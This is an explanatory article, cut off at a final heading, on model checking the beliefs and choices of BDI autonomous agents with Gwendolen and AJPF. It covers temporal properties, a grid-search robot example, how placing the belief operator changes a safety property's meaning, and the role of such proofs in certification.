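# Verifying what an autonomous agent believes: belief-based properties in model checking

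## Agents with explicit beliefs, and how a program is model checked

Belief-based verification checks the decision-making software of autonomous systems, such as unmanned aircraft, satellites and rescue robots, which decide for themselves what to do and when. It applies to programs that make these decisions using an explicit store of beliefs, goals and intentions. An automatic tool called a model checker explores every way the program can run and searches for a run in which the program chooses something unsafe according to its own stored beliefs. If there is no such run, the developers have proved that the program never makes such a choice. The proof does not cover what happens in the world after a choice.

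In this field, an agent is a program that makes its own decisions. A belief is a statement that the program holds in memory, or can derive from what it holds, whether or not the statement is true. For example, a robot believes a room is empty if its program has stored that statement or can derive it, and the method does not require the robot to have a mind.

### A decision-maker on top of a controller

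Keeping an aircraft level requires constantly measuring and correcting quantities that vary continuously, whereas diverting to another airfield is a rare choice among a few options. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a layered design that gives each job to its own component. The bottom layer is the hardware: sensors, propulsion and actuators. Above it, a continuous control system, which in an aircraft is the autopilot, handles the fine detail of movement. The agent sits on top, in roughly the position of the human pilot it replaces. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there alone, and the agent has little more to do until the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

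Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, built a satellite system whose controller works with readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while its agent works with statements such as "a thruster is broken". A component between the two, called the abstraction engine, turns the readings into statements. The agent hardly ever needs the exact number, only whether it has crossed a threshold. Because the answer is either yes or no, the agent's decisions move through separate states that a computer can search.

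The older approach puts both the decision-making and the physics into one hybrid automaton, a set of discrete states in which equations describe how continuous quantities change. In a thermostat, for example, one equation governs the rising temperature in the state "heating on". At 21 degrees, a condition forces a jump to "heating off", where a different equation applies. This works for a thermostat, but when decisions are complicated, the reasoning and the physics become tangled, and the automaton is hard to read and reuse. The most common class of automata that tools can check also restricts conditions to simple combinations of linear inequalities, so an inference that should take one step has to become a chain of artificial states. Dennis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, as evidence that such designs scale worse than agent-based ones as decisions grow more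 complex.

Another reason for the split is that it makes accidents and near misses easier to investigate. An investigator will want to know why the system acted as it did. A program that chooses actions from stored beliefs and goals can report the information and goals it acted on. Such an account is much harder to get from a hybrid automaton or a neural network. Fisher and colleagues allow neural networks in the control layer, but the method cannot be applied if a network also makes the high-level choices, because the system then has no explicit beliefs to inspect.

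Once a system is split into two parts, converting it back into a single hybrid automaton is difficult, so the established tools for checking hybrid automata are no longer suitable. Belief-based verification grew out of the attempt to fill that gap.

### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The usual design for the top layer is the BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea came from philosophy, where Michael Bratman's 1987 book on intentions, plans and practical reasoning treated intention as a state separate from belief and desire. On his account, a person who intends to do something has settled on it and arranges other plans around it. In the early 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this account into a software architecture and a logic. The logic adds operators for "the agent believes", "the agent desires" and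 "the agent intends" to a logic of time. Its rules require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not to be true.

A working program represents beliefs, desires and intentions as data. The belief base is the set of statements the agent currently stores as beliefs about itself, other agents and its surroundings. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are goals for which it has selected a plan.

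Programmers write the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger (usually a new goal or a new belief), a guard that states what the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and a body of steps to carry out. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the guard is that the agent believes it has money and has no food. In the body, the agent goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. Buying and eating are actions, which the agent delegates to other parts of the system. The last step only writes to memory, and the program runs it because it has reached the end of the plan, without any sensor confirming that the agent ate.

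Several programming languages follow this pattern. Most of them descend from AgentSpeak, which Rao published in 1996. One descendant is Gwendolen, which the examples below use. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) represents an intention as a stack of steps, each stored with the event that put it there. An agent with the goal of cleaning a room might hold the steps "go to room 1" and "vacuum room 1". To carry out the first step, it needs a plan for getting there. If it believes that the room is upstairs, the plan that fits puts "go to the stairs" on top of the stack, above "vacuum room 1".

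### One turn of the reasoning cycle

A Gwendolen agent repeats a fixed cycle of six stages. In the perception stage, the interpreter, which is the software that executes the agent's program, polls the sensors, updates the belief base with any new percepts, and processes incoming messages. A percept is a discrete piece of information that reaches the agent from outside, such as "obstacle ahead". The interpreter then selects one intention to work on, by default the most recent one that is not waiting for some belief to arrive.

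If the top of that intention is a goal without a plan, the interpreter collects every plan whose trigger matches and whose guard follows from the agent's current beliefs. It takes the first one unless the programmer has supplied another rule. If no plan fits, it flags the goal as a problem, and the program may suspend the intention until the agent's beliefs change. Finally, the interpreter executes one step from the top of the intention. This step may be an action, a message, a change to the belief base or the adoption of a new goal. The loop then starts again.

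The interpreter runs one step of a plan per turn, so a five-step plan takes at least five turns, and new percepts can arrive between any two of them. Under Dennis's rules, the interpreter tests a plan's guard when it chooses the plan and does not retest it before later steps. The last action can therefore run after the belief that justified the plan has disappeared, unless the programmer has written code to catch the change.

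### A robot that searches a grid

The running example comes from Dennis and colleagues, who simplified the RoboCup Rescue scenario, in which robots look for survivors in collapsed buildings. The world is a grid, 3 × 3 squares in the basic case, with at most one human on it. The robot's sensor detects the human only when both are in the same square. The 2013 preprint, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, lists the core of the program, which consists of two belief rules and six plans.

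The robot has the goal "leave", which stands for a state in which it believes it can leave the area. This is an achievement goal, so if a plan ends and the robot still does not hold this belief, the interpreter plans again.

The belief rules let the agent derive statements it has not stored. Under one rule, it believes the area is empty if it believes every square on the grid is empty. Under the other, a square counts as unchecked if the agent has no belief that it is in that square, that the square is empty, or that a human is there. Both rules treat anything the agent does not believe as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

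Five of the plans respond to the goal of leaving:

| What the agent believes | What the plan does |
|---|---|
| No position recorded; some square is unchecked | Records that square as its position and drives there |
| It is in a square, with no belief that a human is there or that the area is empty; another square is unchecked | Marks the current square as empty, records the other square as its position and drives there |
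| As in the row above, but no square is unchecked | Marks the current square as empty and deletes its position |
| It is in a square and a human is there | Adds the belief "found" |
| The area is empty | Adds the belief "leave" |

The sixth plan responds to the new belief "found". It sends the human's position to a second robot, records that it has sent the message, and adds the belief "leave". The second robot's job is to lift rubble.

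Suppose the sensor never reports anyone. The robot enters the grid with the first plan, moves on eight times with the second, and marks the ninth square as empty with the third. It now believes every square is empty, so it can derive that the area is empty, and the fifth plan ends the search. The agent has selected a plan eleven times in all. If the sensor reports a human during the search, the fourth plan applies instead and the robot sends the message. The agent can come to believe a human is present only through a sensor report.

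The robot in this program writes its new square into its belief base before it starts to drive, instead of perceiving its position. The belief is therefore false at first, and it stays false if the wheels jam. Dennis and colleagues accepted this to keep the example small, but they call it dangerous in practice.

### Temporal properties and model checking

A requirement on such a program usually concerns whole runs, where a run is the possibly infinite sequence of states the program passes through. Temporal logic adds operators to ordinary logic that refer to moments in a run. □p means that p holds at every moment from now on, and ◊p means that p holds now or at some later moment. Each operator can be defined from the other using negation, since □p is equivalent to ¬◊¬p. Many tools start from a more general operator, "until". The formula p U q holds if q is true now or at some later moment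 and p is true at every moment before that, so ◊q can be written as "true U q".

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, written □¬bad. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, written ◊good. One can also nest the operators. For example, □(request ⇒ ◊answer) requires an answer after every request.

To refute a safety property, it is enough to show the run up to the moment when the robot hits the wall. No finite stretch of a run refutes a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. However, model checkers of this sort assume that a run contains only finitely many different states. So if the good thing never happens in some run, then at least one such run ends in a loop, for example with a robot driving back and forth between two squares. Showing that loop refutes the property.

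Model checking explores all of a system's possible executions to test whether a logical property holds. In the usual procedure, the tool first translates the negation of the property into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. It then steps this automaton alongside the system. Where the system has more than one possible next step, the tool follows one branch and returns later to the others. It abandons a branch when it reaches a combination of system and automaton states that it has already explored. If it finds a run that the automaton accepts, it returns that run as a counterexample, which shows step by step how the failure occurs. If it finishes the search without finding one, the property holds on every run, whereas testing checks only a sample of runs.

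Model checking is difficult because a program can have a very large number of states. Ten independent yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give over a million. Much of the research on model checking is about how to avoid visiting states that cannot change the answer.

### Checking the program itself

In traditional model checking, someone reads the design or the code, writes a smaller description of it (the model) in the tool's language, and checks the model. The result holds for the real program only as far as the model is faithful. A hand-built model of the search robot would naturally treat "go to an unchecked square" as a single step. The Gwendolen program takes several steps (mark a square, delete a position, add a position, drive), and new percepts can arrive between them. A mistake in the order of those steps would not appear in the model.

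Program model checking applies the search to the program that will run. Java Pathfinder, a NASA tool, does this for Java programs by replacing the virtual machine, the software that normally executes Java code, with one that can save a point in the execution, follow one continuation, then return and follow another. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so Java Pathfinder can run the interpreter while the interpreter runs the agent's code. An extension, Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF), gives the model checker access to the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, so that properties can refer to them. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check, for example, that the search robot never believes it can leave unless it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty.

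Running the real code is slow because a program has many more instructions than a model of it. For the search robot's property about leaving, Dennis and colleagues report 52 states and 31 seconds on the 3 × 3 grid, against 187 states and just over 14 minutes on a 6 × 6 grid. Each additional square adds five states, but the time increases about 27-fold. They attribute this increase in time to Gwendolen's inefficient handling of the two belief rules, which the checker has to execute repeatedly. A hand-built model would have left out that inefficiency.

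Relying on real software also brings practical constraints. In *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, Dennis (2024) tells users to install Java 8 because the packaged version of Java Pathfinder does not work with later versions. The manual also describes a compromise in which AJPF automatically generates a model from the agent program and passes it to a conventional model checker such as SPIN.

Even program model checking needs a model of the world outside the program. The search robot's program does nothing useful until it receives a percept indicating whether there is a human in the square, and during checking there is no real sensor or rubble. A verification environment has to stand in for the world and supply the percepts, and someone has to decide which percepts it may supply.

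## Why check the agent's choices instead of their outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue for proving that the agent always tries to meet its requirements and never chooses an option that it believes will lead to a bad situation. A developer could instead try to build a realistic simulation of the rubble, the wheels and the sensor, and prove that the search robot always finds the survivor in it. Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety requirement, □¬bad, with □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". The new requirement is met if the agent believes at every moment that nothing bad is happening, even if that belief is false.

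Checking an agent's choices instead of their outcomes needs a justification, because a passenger cares whether the aircraft crashes, not what its software believed. Four claims, some stronger than others, support the approach: no model of the world is exact, proofs about outcomes contain hidden assumptions, people judge a human operator by the quality of their choices, and knowingly causing harm differs from causing it through a false belief.

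### Inexact models and hidden assumptions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that nobody can be certain what effect an action will have, because every model of the world is an approximation. Dennis and colleagues add that a coarse model may be far from the real system, while a detailed one tends to become something like a hybrid automaton with probabilities added, which is very hard to analyse.

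All of this is true of every branch of engineering, but an inexact model can still support a useful proof if its assumptions are cautious. Dennis and colleagues rely on such a model in their cruise-control example. It comes from earlier work by Loos and colleagues, who proved that cars in a mathematical model never collide if each keeps a certain distance from the car in front. The formula for that distance uses the cars' positions and speeds, limits on braking and acceleration, and the longest possible reaction time. An engineer who doubts the numbers can choose more pessimistic ones. Dennis and colleagues then wrote an agent with goals of its own, such as driving at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. This result about belief is useful largely because Loos and colleagues had already proved that keeping the distance prevents collisions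 in their model.

Without a perfect model of the physics, we should not expect certainty from proofs about outcomes, but they can still be worth doing. It makes sense to analyse the agent's program separately from the physics, because a model checker can run the program itself and examine it exactly, whereas any analysis of the physics has to approximate.

When developers model a whole system together with its surroundings, they bury assumptions in executable code. Dennis and colleagues say these assumptions "may not be explicit to end users, or even to the modellers". For example, if a simulated sensor always detects a human in the robot's square, the developers could prove that the robot finds every survivor on the grid, but a reader would have to study the simulator's code to learn that the proof assumes a perfect sensor.

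Belief-based proofs can also have hidden assumptions, since the checker still needs a verification environment. In Dennis's later paper, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, one component of a rescue rover had to select the position with the strongest heat signal unless the rover needed recharging. Dennis reports that the check covered only particular positions written into the verification environment, so the proof was narrower than this general requirement. The proof by Loos and colleagues concerns outcomes, but its main physical assumptions appear as symbols in a formula. Whether assumptions are visible therefore depends on how carefully people write their proofs. The advantage of the belief-based method is that its users begin with an environment that assumes very little and add further assumptions as separate, readable statements.

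### Judging the agent as one would judge a pilot

People do not usually call a pilot or a rescue worker incompetent just because something went wrong. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, a person behaves safely if they take into account all the information they have access to and competently make the safest decision they consider possible. The authors apply the same standard to the search robot. It may leave behind a survivor whom its sensors cannot detect under rubble, but this does not make the robot incorrect, since it made the best decision it could with the information it had. Dennis and colleagues describe the aim as finding out whether an agent would make the same decisions as a human operator given the same information from its sensors.

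A human operator would often do more with the same information. A rescue worker who hears nothing under a concrete slab knows that someone could still be there, and might call out, move some debris, or come back with a dog. The search robot's program contains no belief about how reliable its sensor is, and it marks the square as empty when the sensor detects nothing. Few people would consider a rescue worker competent if they did the same. A programmer could add plans for searching again, but proving that the robot acts correctly on its present beliefs would not reveal the need for those plans.

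On a conventional flight, the pilot also helps to notice other aircraft by sight. An unmanned aircraft needs new equipment for this, and that equipment has no record of service alongside a pilot. Dennis and colleagues explain that, in many of the cases that interest them, engineers already trust the control system and mainly want to know whether the new decision-maker behaves as a human operator should. That trust is reasonable for an autopilot, which was flying aircraft before anyone removed the pilot, but less reasonable for the new detection equipment. In the unmanned-aircraft study that Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe, the unit that raised alerts about other aircraft was part of a simulation.

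Authorities test a pilot's eyesight before they let the pilot fly, so anyone who later judges the pilot's decisions can take adequate vision for granted. More generally, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that regulations rest on unstated assumptions about human capabilities and attitudes. They add that the rules also leave much of the decision-making unwritten. Regulators expect a trained operator to behave "professionally" without defining the term, and they rarely list the things that any human would know never to do. Comparing an agent to a human operator therefore gives developers only part of a specification.

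In their tutorial slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis call it "clearly impossible" to verify that an agent is equivalent to a pilot. They instead check the agent against a few selected rules of the air, and acknowledge that there is more to being a pilot than following those rules.

### Deliberate and accidental harm

Here, an agent does harm deliberately if it takes an action it believes is dangerous. If it lacks that belief, the harm is accidental, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster call the agent "innocent". They regard deliberate harm as more serious, partly because the public would, and partly because few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot.

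The second reason holds even if we don't blame machines for anything. Better sensors can help an agent that acts dangerously out of ignorance, but not one that has the right information and acts dangerously anyway. After an accident, engineers can use this distinction to decide whether to repair the sensing or the plans.

A deliberate breach is not always worse than a mistaken one. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues compare two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit, while the other believes that speeding briefly is the best or only way to avoid an accident. Many people would prefer the second car, although they note that German law at the time did not allow speeding even in a life-threatening situation. A certifier may therefore need to know a program's reasons, but showing that the program knowingly broke a rule does not settle whether its choice was wrong.

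Work on intention in autonomous agents partly supports the distinction. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that manufacturers should answer to a higher standard if their agents harm people intentionally than if they do so negligently or by accident. It also says that intention to harm is easy to determine in a BDI agent, whose intentions are explicit. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) takes the same view and notes that no comprehensive liability framework for autonomous agents exists yet, so the higher standard is a proposal about what the law should be. Both works distinguish intentional, negligent and accidental harm, while Fisher, Dennis and Webster leave out negligence.

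The belief-based requirement might excuse harm that an agent foresees but does not want, as some definitions of intention do. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Bob knowingly destroys Alice's car as a side effect of something else he is doing. Under the paper's definition, he does not intend to destroy it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that such a narrow definition can let unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side effects. Criminal law addresses this problem with oblique intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) offers definitions of direct and oblique intent that could be used to test software.

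The belief-based requirement forbids the agent from adopting a goal if it believes that achieving the goal leads to something bad, even if the bad thing is not part of what it wants. A program that behaved like Bob would fail the check, provided it believed the car would be destroyed.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on responsibility for civilian harm in military teams of humans and AI, defines a reckless person as one who can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person as one who fails to consider probable harmful consequences. Someone who lacks the relevant information escapes blame unless their own actions kept them from getting it. A belief-based check has no such exception. An agent that believes less about danger has fewer opportunities to choose it deliberately, and even an agent with no sensors can pass.

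*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines a degree of blameworthiness that does not depend on intention, and defines intention separately. A proof that an agent never intends harm would therefore not show that it is blameless under that definition.

A program does not choose its own sensors, so the charge of culpable ignorance applies to the people who built or deployed it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies this idea to companies. It treats a company as reckless if it runs an information-processing system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable, and as negligent if poor information reflects a general failure to take due care. The law is harder to apply to individual users. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that negligence requires foreseeable harm, but an AI agent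 may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The paper predicts that negligence will become more relevant as the dangers become better known.

A belief-based proof may make it harder for developers to plead ignorance. Once they have proved that the agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe, they know that much of the remaining danger comes from its missing or false beliefs. If they then deploy it without testing the sensors, their conduct looks closer to recklessness than to an accident.

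### Correct choices and accurate beliefs

Fisher, Dennis and Webster do not claim that accurate beliefs are unimportant. They propose to replace the single question of whether a system is correct with two:

1. Does the system make only correct choices, given what it believes?
2. How accurate and reliable are those beliefs?

Their proofs answer only the first.

A small example in Dennis's later paper shows the kind of mistake that checking an agent's choices can find. A robot has two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. There are four combinations of these beliefs to check. If the programmer has given the path plan the higher priority, a robot that believes there is both an obstacle and a path will keep driving. The model checker finds this mistake. Dennis says that errors like this, where the program mishandles events that happen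 at the same time, are typical of those the approach detects. They are also easy to miss in testing, because a tester has to think of the right combination.

Now suppose the priorities are right and the robot's camera doesn't detect a glass door. The robot never believes there is an obstacle, so it follows the path into the door. The property "if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop" still holds.

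Showing that every belief is true would not be enough either. The robot in front of the glass door correctly believes there is a path, and if it has no belief about the door, it has no false belief about it. Answering the second question therefore requires checking what the agent fails to notice as well as what it gets wrong. It also requires checking the agent's actions, since a robot with perfect beliefs will still hit the door if its brakes fail. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would count the brake failure as an unforeseen consequence, due to the agent's weak model of its surroundings. In practice, Dennis and colleagues leave the brakes to a separate analysis of the control system.

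Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their cruise-control example assumes some other component correctly calculates whether the distance is safe. They also think it very likely that nobody can guarantee correct sensor data, so they would like to prove probabilistic statements instead. As an illustration, they suppose that sensors and actions each work correctly 98% of the time, and that one could then prove that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. Such a theorem would still be about the agent's beliefs, so proving something about the world would take a further step.

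One objection to checking an agent's choices is that outcomes are what injure people. Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply that, without a complete model of the environment, one can show that a system will always try to achieve something, but not that it will always succeed. This is too pessimistic, because in the cruise-control case one can prove that the modelled cars never collide, given stated limits on braking and reaction time.

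Dennis gives a better answer in a later paper, arguing that truly verifying an autonomous system means verifying each of its software components with suitable tools and then combining the results. The paper also proposes a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the environment still behaves as the proof assumed. The monitor helps, but it can miss false reports from a faulty sensor if they fit the assumed pattern. Dennis also leaves open what should happen after a warning. The system might log the problem, hand control to a human or enter a safe mode, but in a fast-moving car only some of these responses would come in time. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a belief-based proof establishes safety, but not the claim that it is evidence about one component.

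### The role in certification

Evidence about one component could be most useful in certification. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe certification as a negotiation in which an applicant tries to convince a legal authority that they have explored the relevant safety requirements and dealt with them properly. For a conventional aircraft, the applicant usually assumes that the pilot, given appropriate information and capabilities, will act to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely analyses the pilot's choices further. If software replaces the pilot, the applicant can examine the software's choices in detail and prove that it will act to keep the aircraft safe under those conditions, instead of assuming it.

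This modest role suits the method well, but the proof depends on the same condition as the old assumption, "given appropriate information and capabilities". Someone still has to show that the software receives the information a pilot would have had. Fisher and Dennis say in their slides that this form of verification is "clearly not sufficient for certifying UAVs" (unmanned aircraft).

Regulation is not ready for such proofs either. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues found that most existing standards covered autonomy barely or not at all. Many approaches also assume that engineers can list every hazard in advance and that the list will not change. The authors suggest deriving requirements for the software from how authorities license the humans who now do the job. They also ask regulators to specify how much work a system must do, because an automated air traffic controller could prevent conflicts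 by grounding every aircraft. Belief-based requirements need the same precaution, because an agent could satisfy a rule against knowingly doing anything dangerous by not acting at all.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes how an inspector might use an agent's beliefs to check a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. The inspector wants to check that the rover will not choose to break safety rules, much as they would expect of a human worker, and asks why it cannot go to a certain point. The BDI agent tries out the instruction internally without moving, and the system replies that, according to its map, the point is too close to a storage drum. If the map is wrong, the answer may be wrong too. The design was a proposal that had yet to be implemented, although representatives of the UK's nuclear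 regulator had co-written the principles behind it.

More recent evidence suggests that certification of autonomous systems is still uncommon. In a survey of developers, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports that only 24% of systems had gone through a certification process. This figure is a rough indication at best, because it comes from 41 respondents and some of the standards they named were internal.

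Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report on a 2024 workshop whose 30 participants included Dennis and Fisher, and say that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". They call a system actively safe if it performs only actions that "do not intentionally lead to an unsafe state", so their definition depends on intent. One of their eleven case studies, a robot for inspecting nuclear facilities, uses program model checking alongside simulation and runtime monitoring. Its proposed design also includes a safety system physically separate from the control system, so that safety would not depend on one decision-maker. The report still lists demonstrating acceptable assurance for this robot as an open problem.

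No regulator is known to have accepted a belief-based proof as certification evidence. Part of the difficulty is combining different kinds of verification, which Dennis calls for. Farrell and colleagues say it is still unclear how to bring results from different techniques into "a single, defensible assurance argument", or how much confidence each result deserves. An applicant with a proof about an agent's choices and test results about its sensors would have to solve that problem.

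## How a property about beliefs is written and evaluated

Developers who use the model checker AJPF write their requirements in a small formal language, so they have to choose between statements that sound alike in English. For example, a robot that has received no information about obstacles satisfies "the robot does not believe there is an obstacle" but not "the robot believes there is no obstacle". Anyone who relies on a proof about an agent's choices therefore needs to know which formula the developers checked.

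### The AJPF property language

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, define the language. It combines temporal operators with operators for beliefs (B), goals (G), actions (A), intentions (I) and percepts (P). A basic formula applies one of these five operators to an atomic statement f without variables, such as at(0,1) for "at square (0,1)". Every operator except P also takes the name of an agent, ag. Developers can negate a formula with "not" (¬), or join two formulas with "or" (∨) or with one of the temporal operators U and R. "And" and "if … then" are abbreviations built from "or" and "not". U is the "until" operator, and R is its counterpart, "release". In the standard reading, p R q requires q to hold up to and including the moment when p first holds, and for ever if p never does, so □q is short for "false R q". (The 2011 paper prints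 the rule for R with p and q swapped, although it describes the operator as standard.)

AJPF evaluates the five agent operators on a program state, which consists of the internal states of all the agents and the state of the simulated environment.

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | The program of ag derives f from its beliefs |
| G(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals, and ag has selected a plan for it |
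| A(ag, f) | The last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the simulated environment |

With only one agent, the name can be left out, as in B f.

AJPF evaluates B f with the routine that the interpreter uses to test the guards of plans, so B f is true exactly when the guard "believes f" would pass. The agent may have derived f using belief rules. In the search robot's program, the robot derives "area empty" if it believes that every square on its list of grid squares is empty. If the programmer forgets to give the robot this list, the condition holds immediately because there are no squares to check. B area_empty is then true before the robot has moved, and the robot leaves without searching. It still satisfies the requirement that it leaves only if it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty.

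The meaning of B thus depends on the interpreter. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) reuses the property language for agents that take account of an organisation they belong to, and notes that the meaning of the operators depends on the system being verified. For programming languages other than Gwendolen, the interpreter may also differ from the language's official rules. Dennis and colleagues built an interpreter for GOAL, another BDI language, and acknowledged in 2011 that they had not proved it equivalent to GOAL's published definition.

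When the search robot adopts the goal of leaving, G leave becomes true, and I leave becomes true once the interpreter selects a plan for that goal.

Under the rule for A, the formula A drive stays true after the robot has driven, until some other action changes the environment. The property □(A drive ⇒ B clear) therefore requires the robot to believe the way is clear when it drives and in every later state before the next action. It can fail if the robot learns of an obstacle after driving, even if it believed the way was clear when it set off.

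With P, developers can write properties about the environment as well as about beliefs. In one test, agents bid for a task on behalf of a manager. Dennis and colleagues checked ◊B(ag1, g), which requires agent 1 eventually to believe g, and ◊P(g), which requires g eventually to hold in the simulated environment. The checks took 152 and 106 states, respectively. P covers only facts that the simulation presents as percepts, so developers cannot use it to write about a simulated wall that never produces one.

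AJPF generally checks properties only at the end of a full reasoning cycle, because each check can create extra branches in the search. It can therefore miss a belief that the agent acquires in the perception stage and a plan step deletes later in the same cycle. In that case, □¬B bad could hold even though the agent briefly believed something bad.

The language is deliberately simple. It cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. Because it also has no quantifiers, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* uses nine statements joined by "and" to say that the search robot eventually believes it has been in every square of a 3 × 3 grid. Requirements written in another formal language may need translating. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), each component of a robot has a contract in first-order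 logic. To check the Gwendolen component, the developers mapped the predicates in its contract to AJPF formulas.

### Where the B goes in "nothing bad ever happens"

The ordinary safety requirement □¬bad has two operators in front of "bad", and B can go in three places:

- □B¬bad: at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening.
- □¬B bad: at no moment does the agent believe that something bad is happening.
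- B□¬bad: the agent believes now that nothing bad will ever happen.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives the formula □B¬bad but explains it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which would be written □¬B bad. A footnote gives B□¬bad as an alternative for agents that can hold beliefs about time.

The formula □B¬bad requires the agent to believe at every moment that bad is false, whereas □¬B bad only requires that it never believe bad is true. If an agent's beliefs are always consistent, as they are in Rao and Georgeff's logic, then □B¬bad implies □¬B bad. The reverse does not follow, because an agent may have no opinion. B□¬bad differs from both because it requires the agent to believe now that bad will never be true. Suppose bad means that a satellite is off its path. At launch the satellite might believe that it will never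 leave its path, then detect an hour later that it has. B□¬bad was true at launch, but □B¬bad is false for the whole run. Conversely, if a satellite believes at every moment that it is on its path but expects at launch to drift off a week later, □B¬bad is true and B□¬bad is false at launch.

AJPF can check □¬B bad as written, but it cannot check formulas with ¬bad or □¬bad inside B, because its grammar allows only atomic statements there. The grammar also excludes the general rule that an agent should never intend a goal it believes leads to something bad, because "leads to" requires an implication inside B.

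Developers can work around the restriction by introducing a new atomic statement, such as "safe", and checking □B safe. The model checker treats "safe" and "unsafe" as unrelated names, so the program has to define the connection between them. If the programmer writes a belief rule under which the way is safe whenever the agent does not believe it is unsafe, B safe means the same as ¬B unsafe, and the stronger requirement becomes equivalent to the weaker one. The two requirements differ only if the agent derives "safe" from positive evidence, such as a sensor reading that indicates a clear path.

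Published formulas do not always follow the grammar. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the property that if the satellite believes it is not on its path, it will eventually intend to return, and they write the condition as B¬on_path. The version they checked presumably encoded "not on the path" in some other way, but the article does not give the encoding.

One of their formulas for an unmanned aircraft also differs from its English version. The underlying rule of the air requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless instructed otherwise. In English, their version applies if the agent believes that nobody has told it otherwise. The formula uses ¬B toldOtherwise, so it also applies if the agent has no belief either way, which makes the requirement stricter. The weak negation in the formula's conclusion, ¬B direction(right), makes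 the requirement more lenient, because an agent that turns right without recording its direction satisfies it.

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating such properties into natural language, so that people without training in logic can check them against the requirements. That is a good idea, but a translation that moves a "not" from one side of "believes" to the other would mislead them.

### Four belief bases

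Suppose a robot's program describes the way ahead with the statements "safe" and "unsafe", and no belief rules connect them. The belief base can then contain either statement, both or neither.

| Belief base | Believes safe (B safe) | Does not believe unsafe (¬B unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| {safe} | True | True |
| {unsafe} | False | False |
| Empty | False | True |
| {safe, unsafe} | True | False |

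One driving rule might permit a robot to drive only if it believes the way is safe, while another permits it to drive as long as it does not believe the way is unsafe. The two rules give different results if the belief base is empty or contradictory. With an empty belief base, the first rule forbids driving because it requires a positive belief, and the second permits it.

If the belief base is contradictory, the positive requirement lets the robot drive and the other stops it. Contradictions can easily arise because the toolkit on which Gwendolen's interpreter is built has a function for checking new beliefs against old ones, but by default it accepts everything. Under the toolkit's standard perception rule, the interpreter deletes a belief that came from a sensor once the sensor stops reporting it, but it does not delete a belief that a plan step added. If a plan adds "safe" and a sensor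 later reports "unsafe", the agent holds both beliefs until another step deletes "safe".

A cautious developer would therefore require both conditions, B safe ∧ ¬B unsafe, which only the first belief base in the table satisfies. With this requirement, the robot may stand still more often, and it will never move if the program cannot acquire the belief "safe".

Fisher, Dennis and Webster use the positive form in their rule for taxiing, □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven). An aircraft agent that has heard nothing about clearance violates this rule if it believes it is taxiing. It would satisfy the rule if the conclusion were ¬B taxiClearanceRefused instead.

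### An agent without sensors

A robot with no sensors, an initially empty belief base and only one plan, to drive forward, cannot acquire the belief "obstacle", so □¬B obstacle holds on every run. AJPF would report success even though the robot would drive into any wall in its path. The requirement □B clear fails in the first state because the belief base is empty.

Verification gives the same empty result for a robot with good sensors if the verification environment never supplies the relevant percept. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* notes that, without a model of the search robot's incoming percepts, verification could have checked only how the robot behaves when it does not believe it can see a human.

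The robot without sensors also satisfies □(B obstacle ⇒ ◊A stop), which requires it to stop eventually whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The robot never has this belief, so the property holds vacuously, meaning that the robot satisfies it without ever having to stop.

### Detecting vacuous proofs

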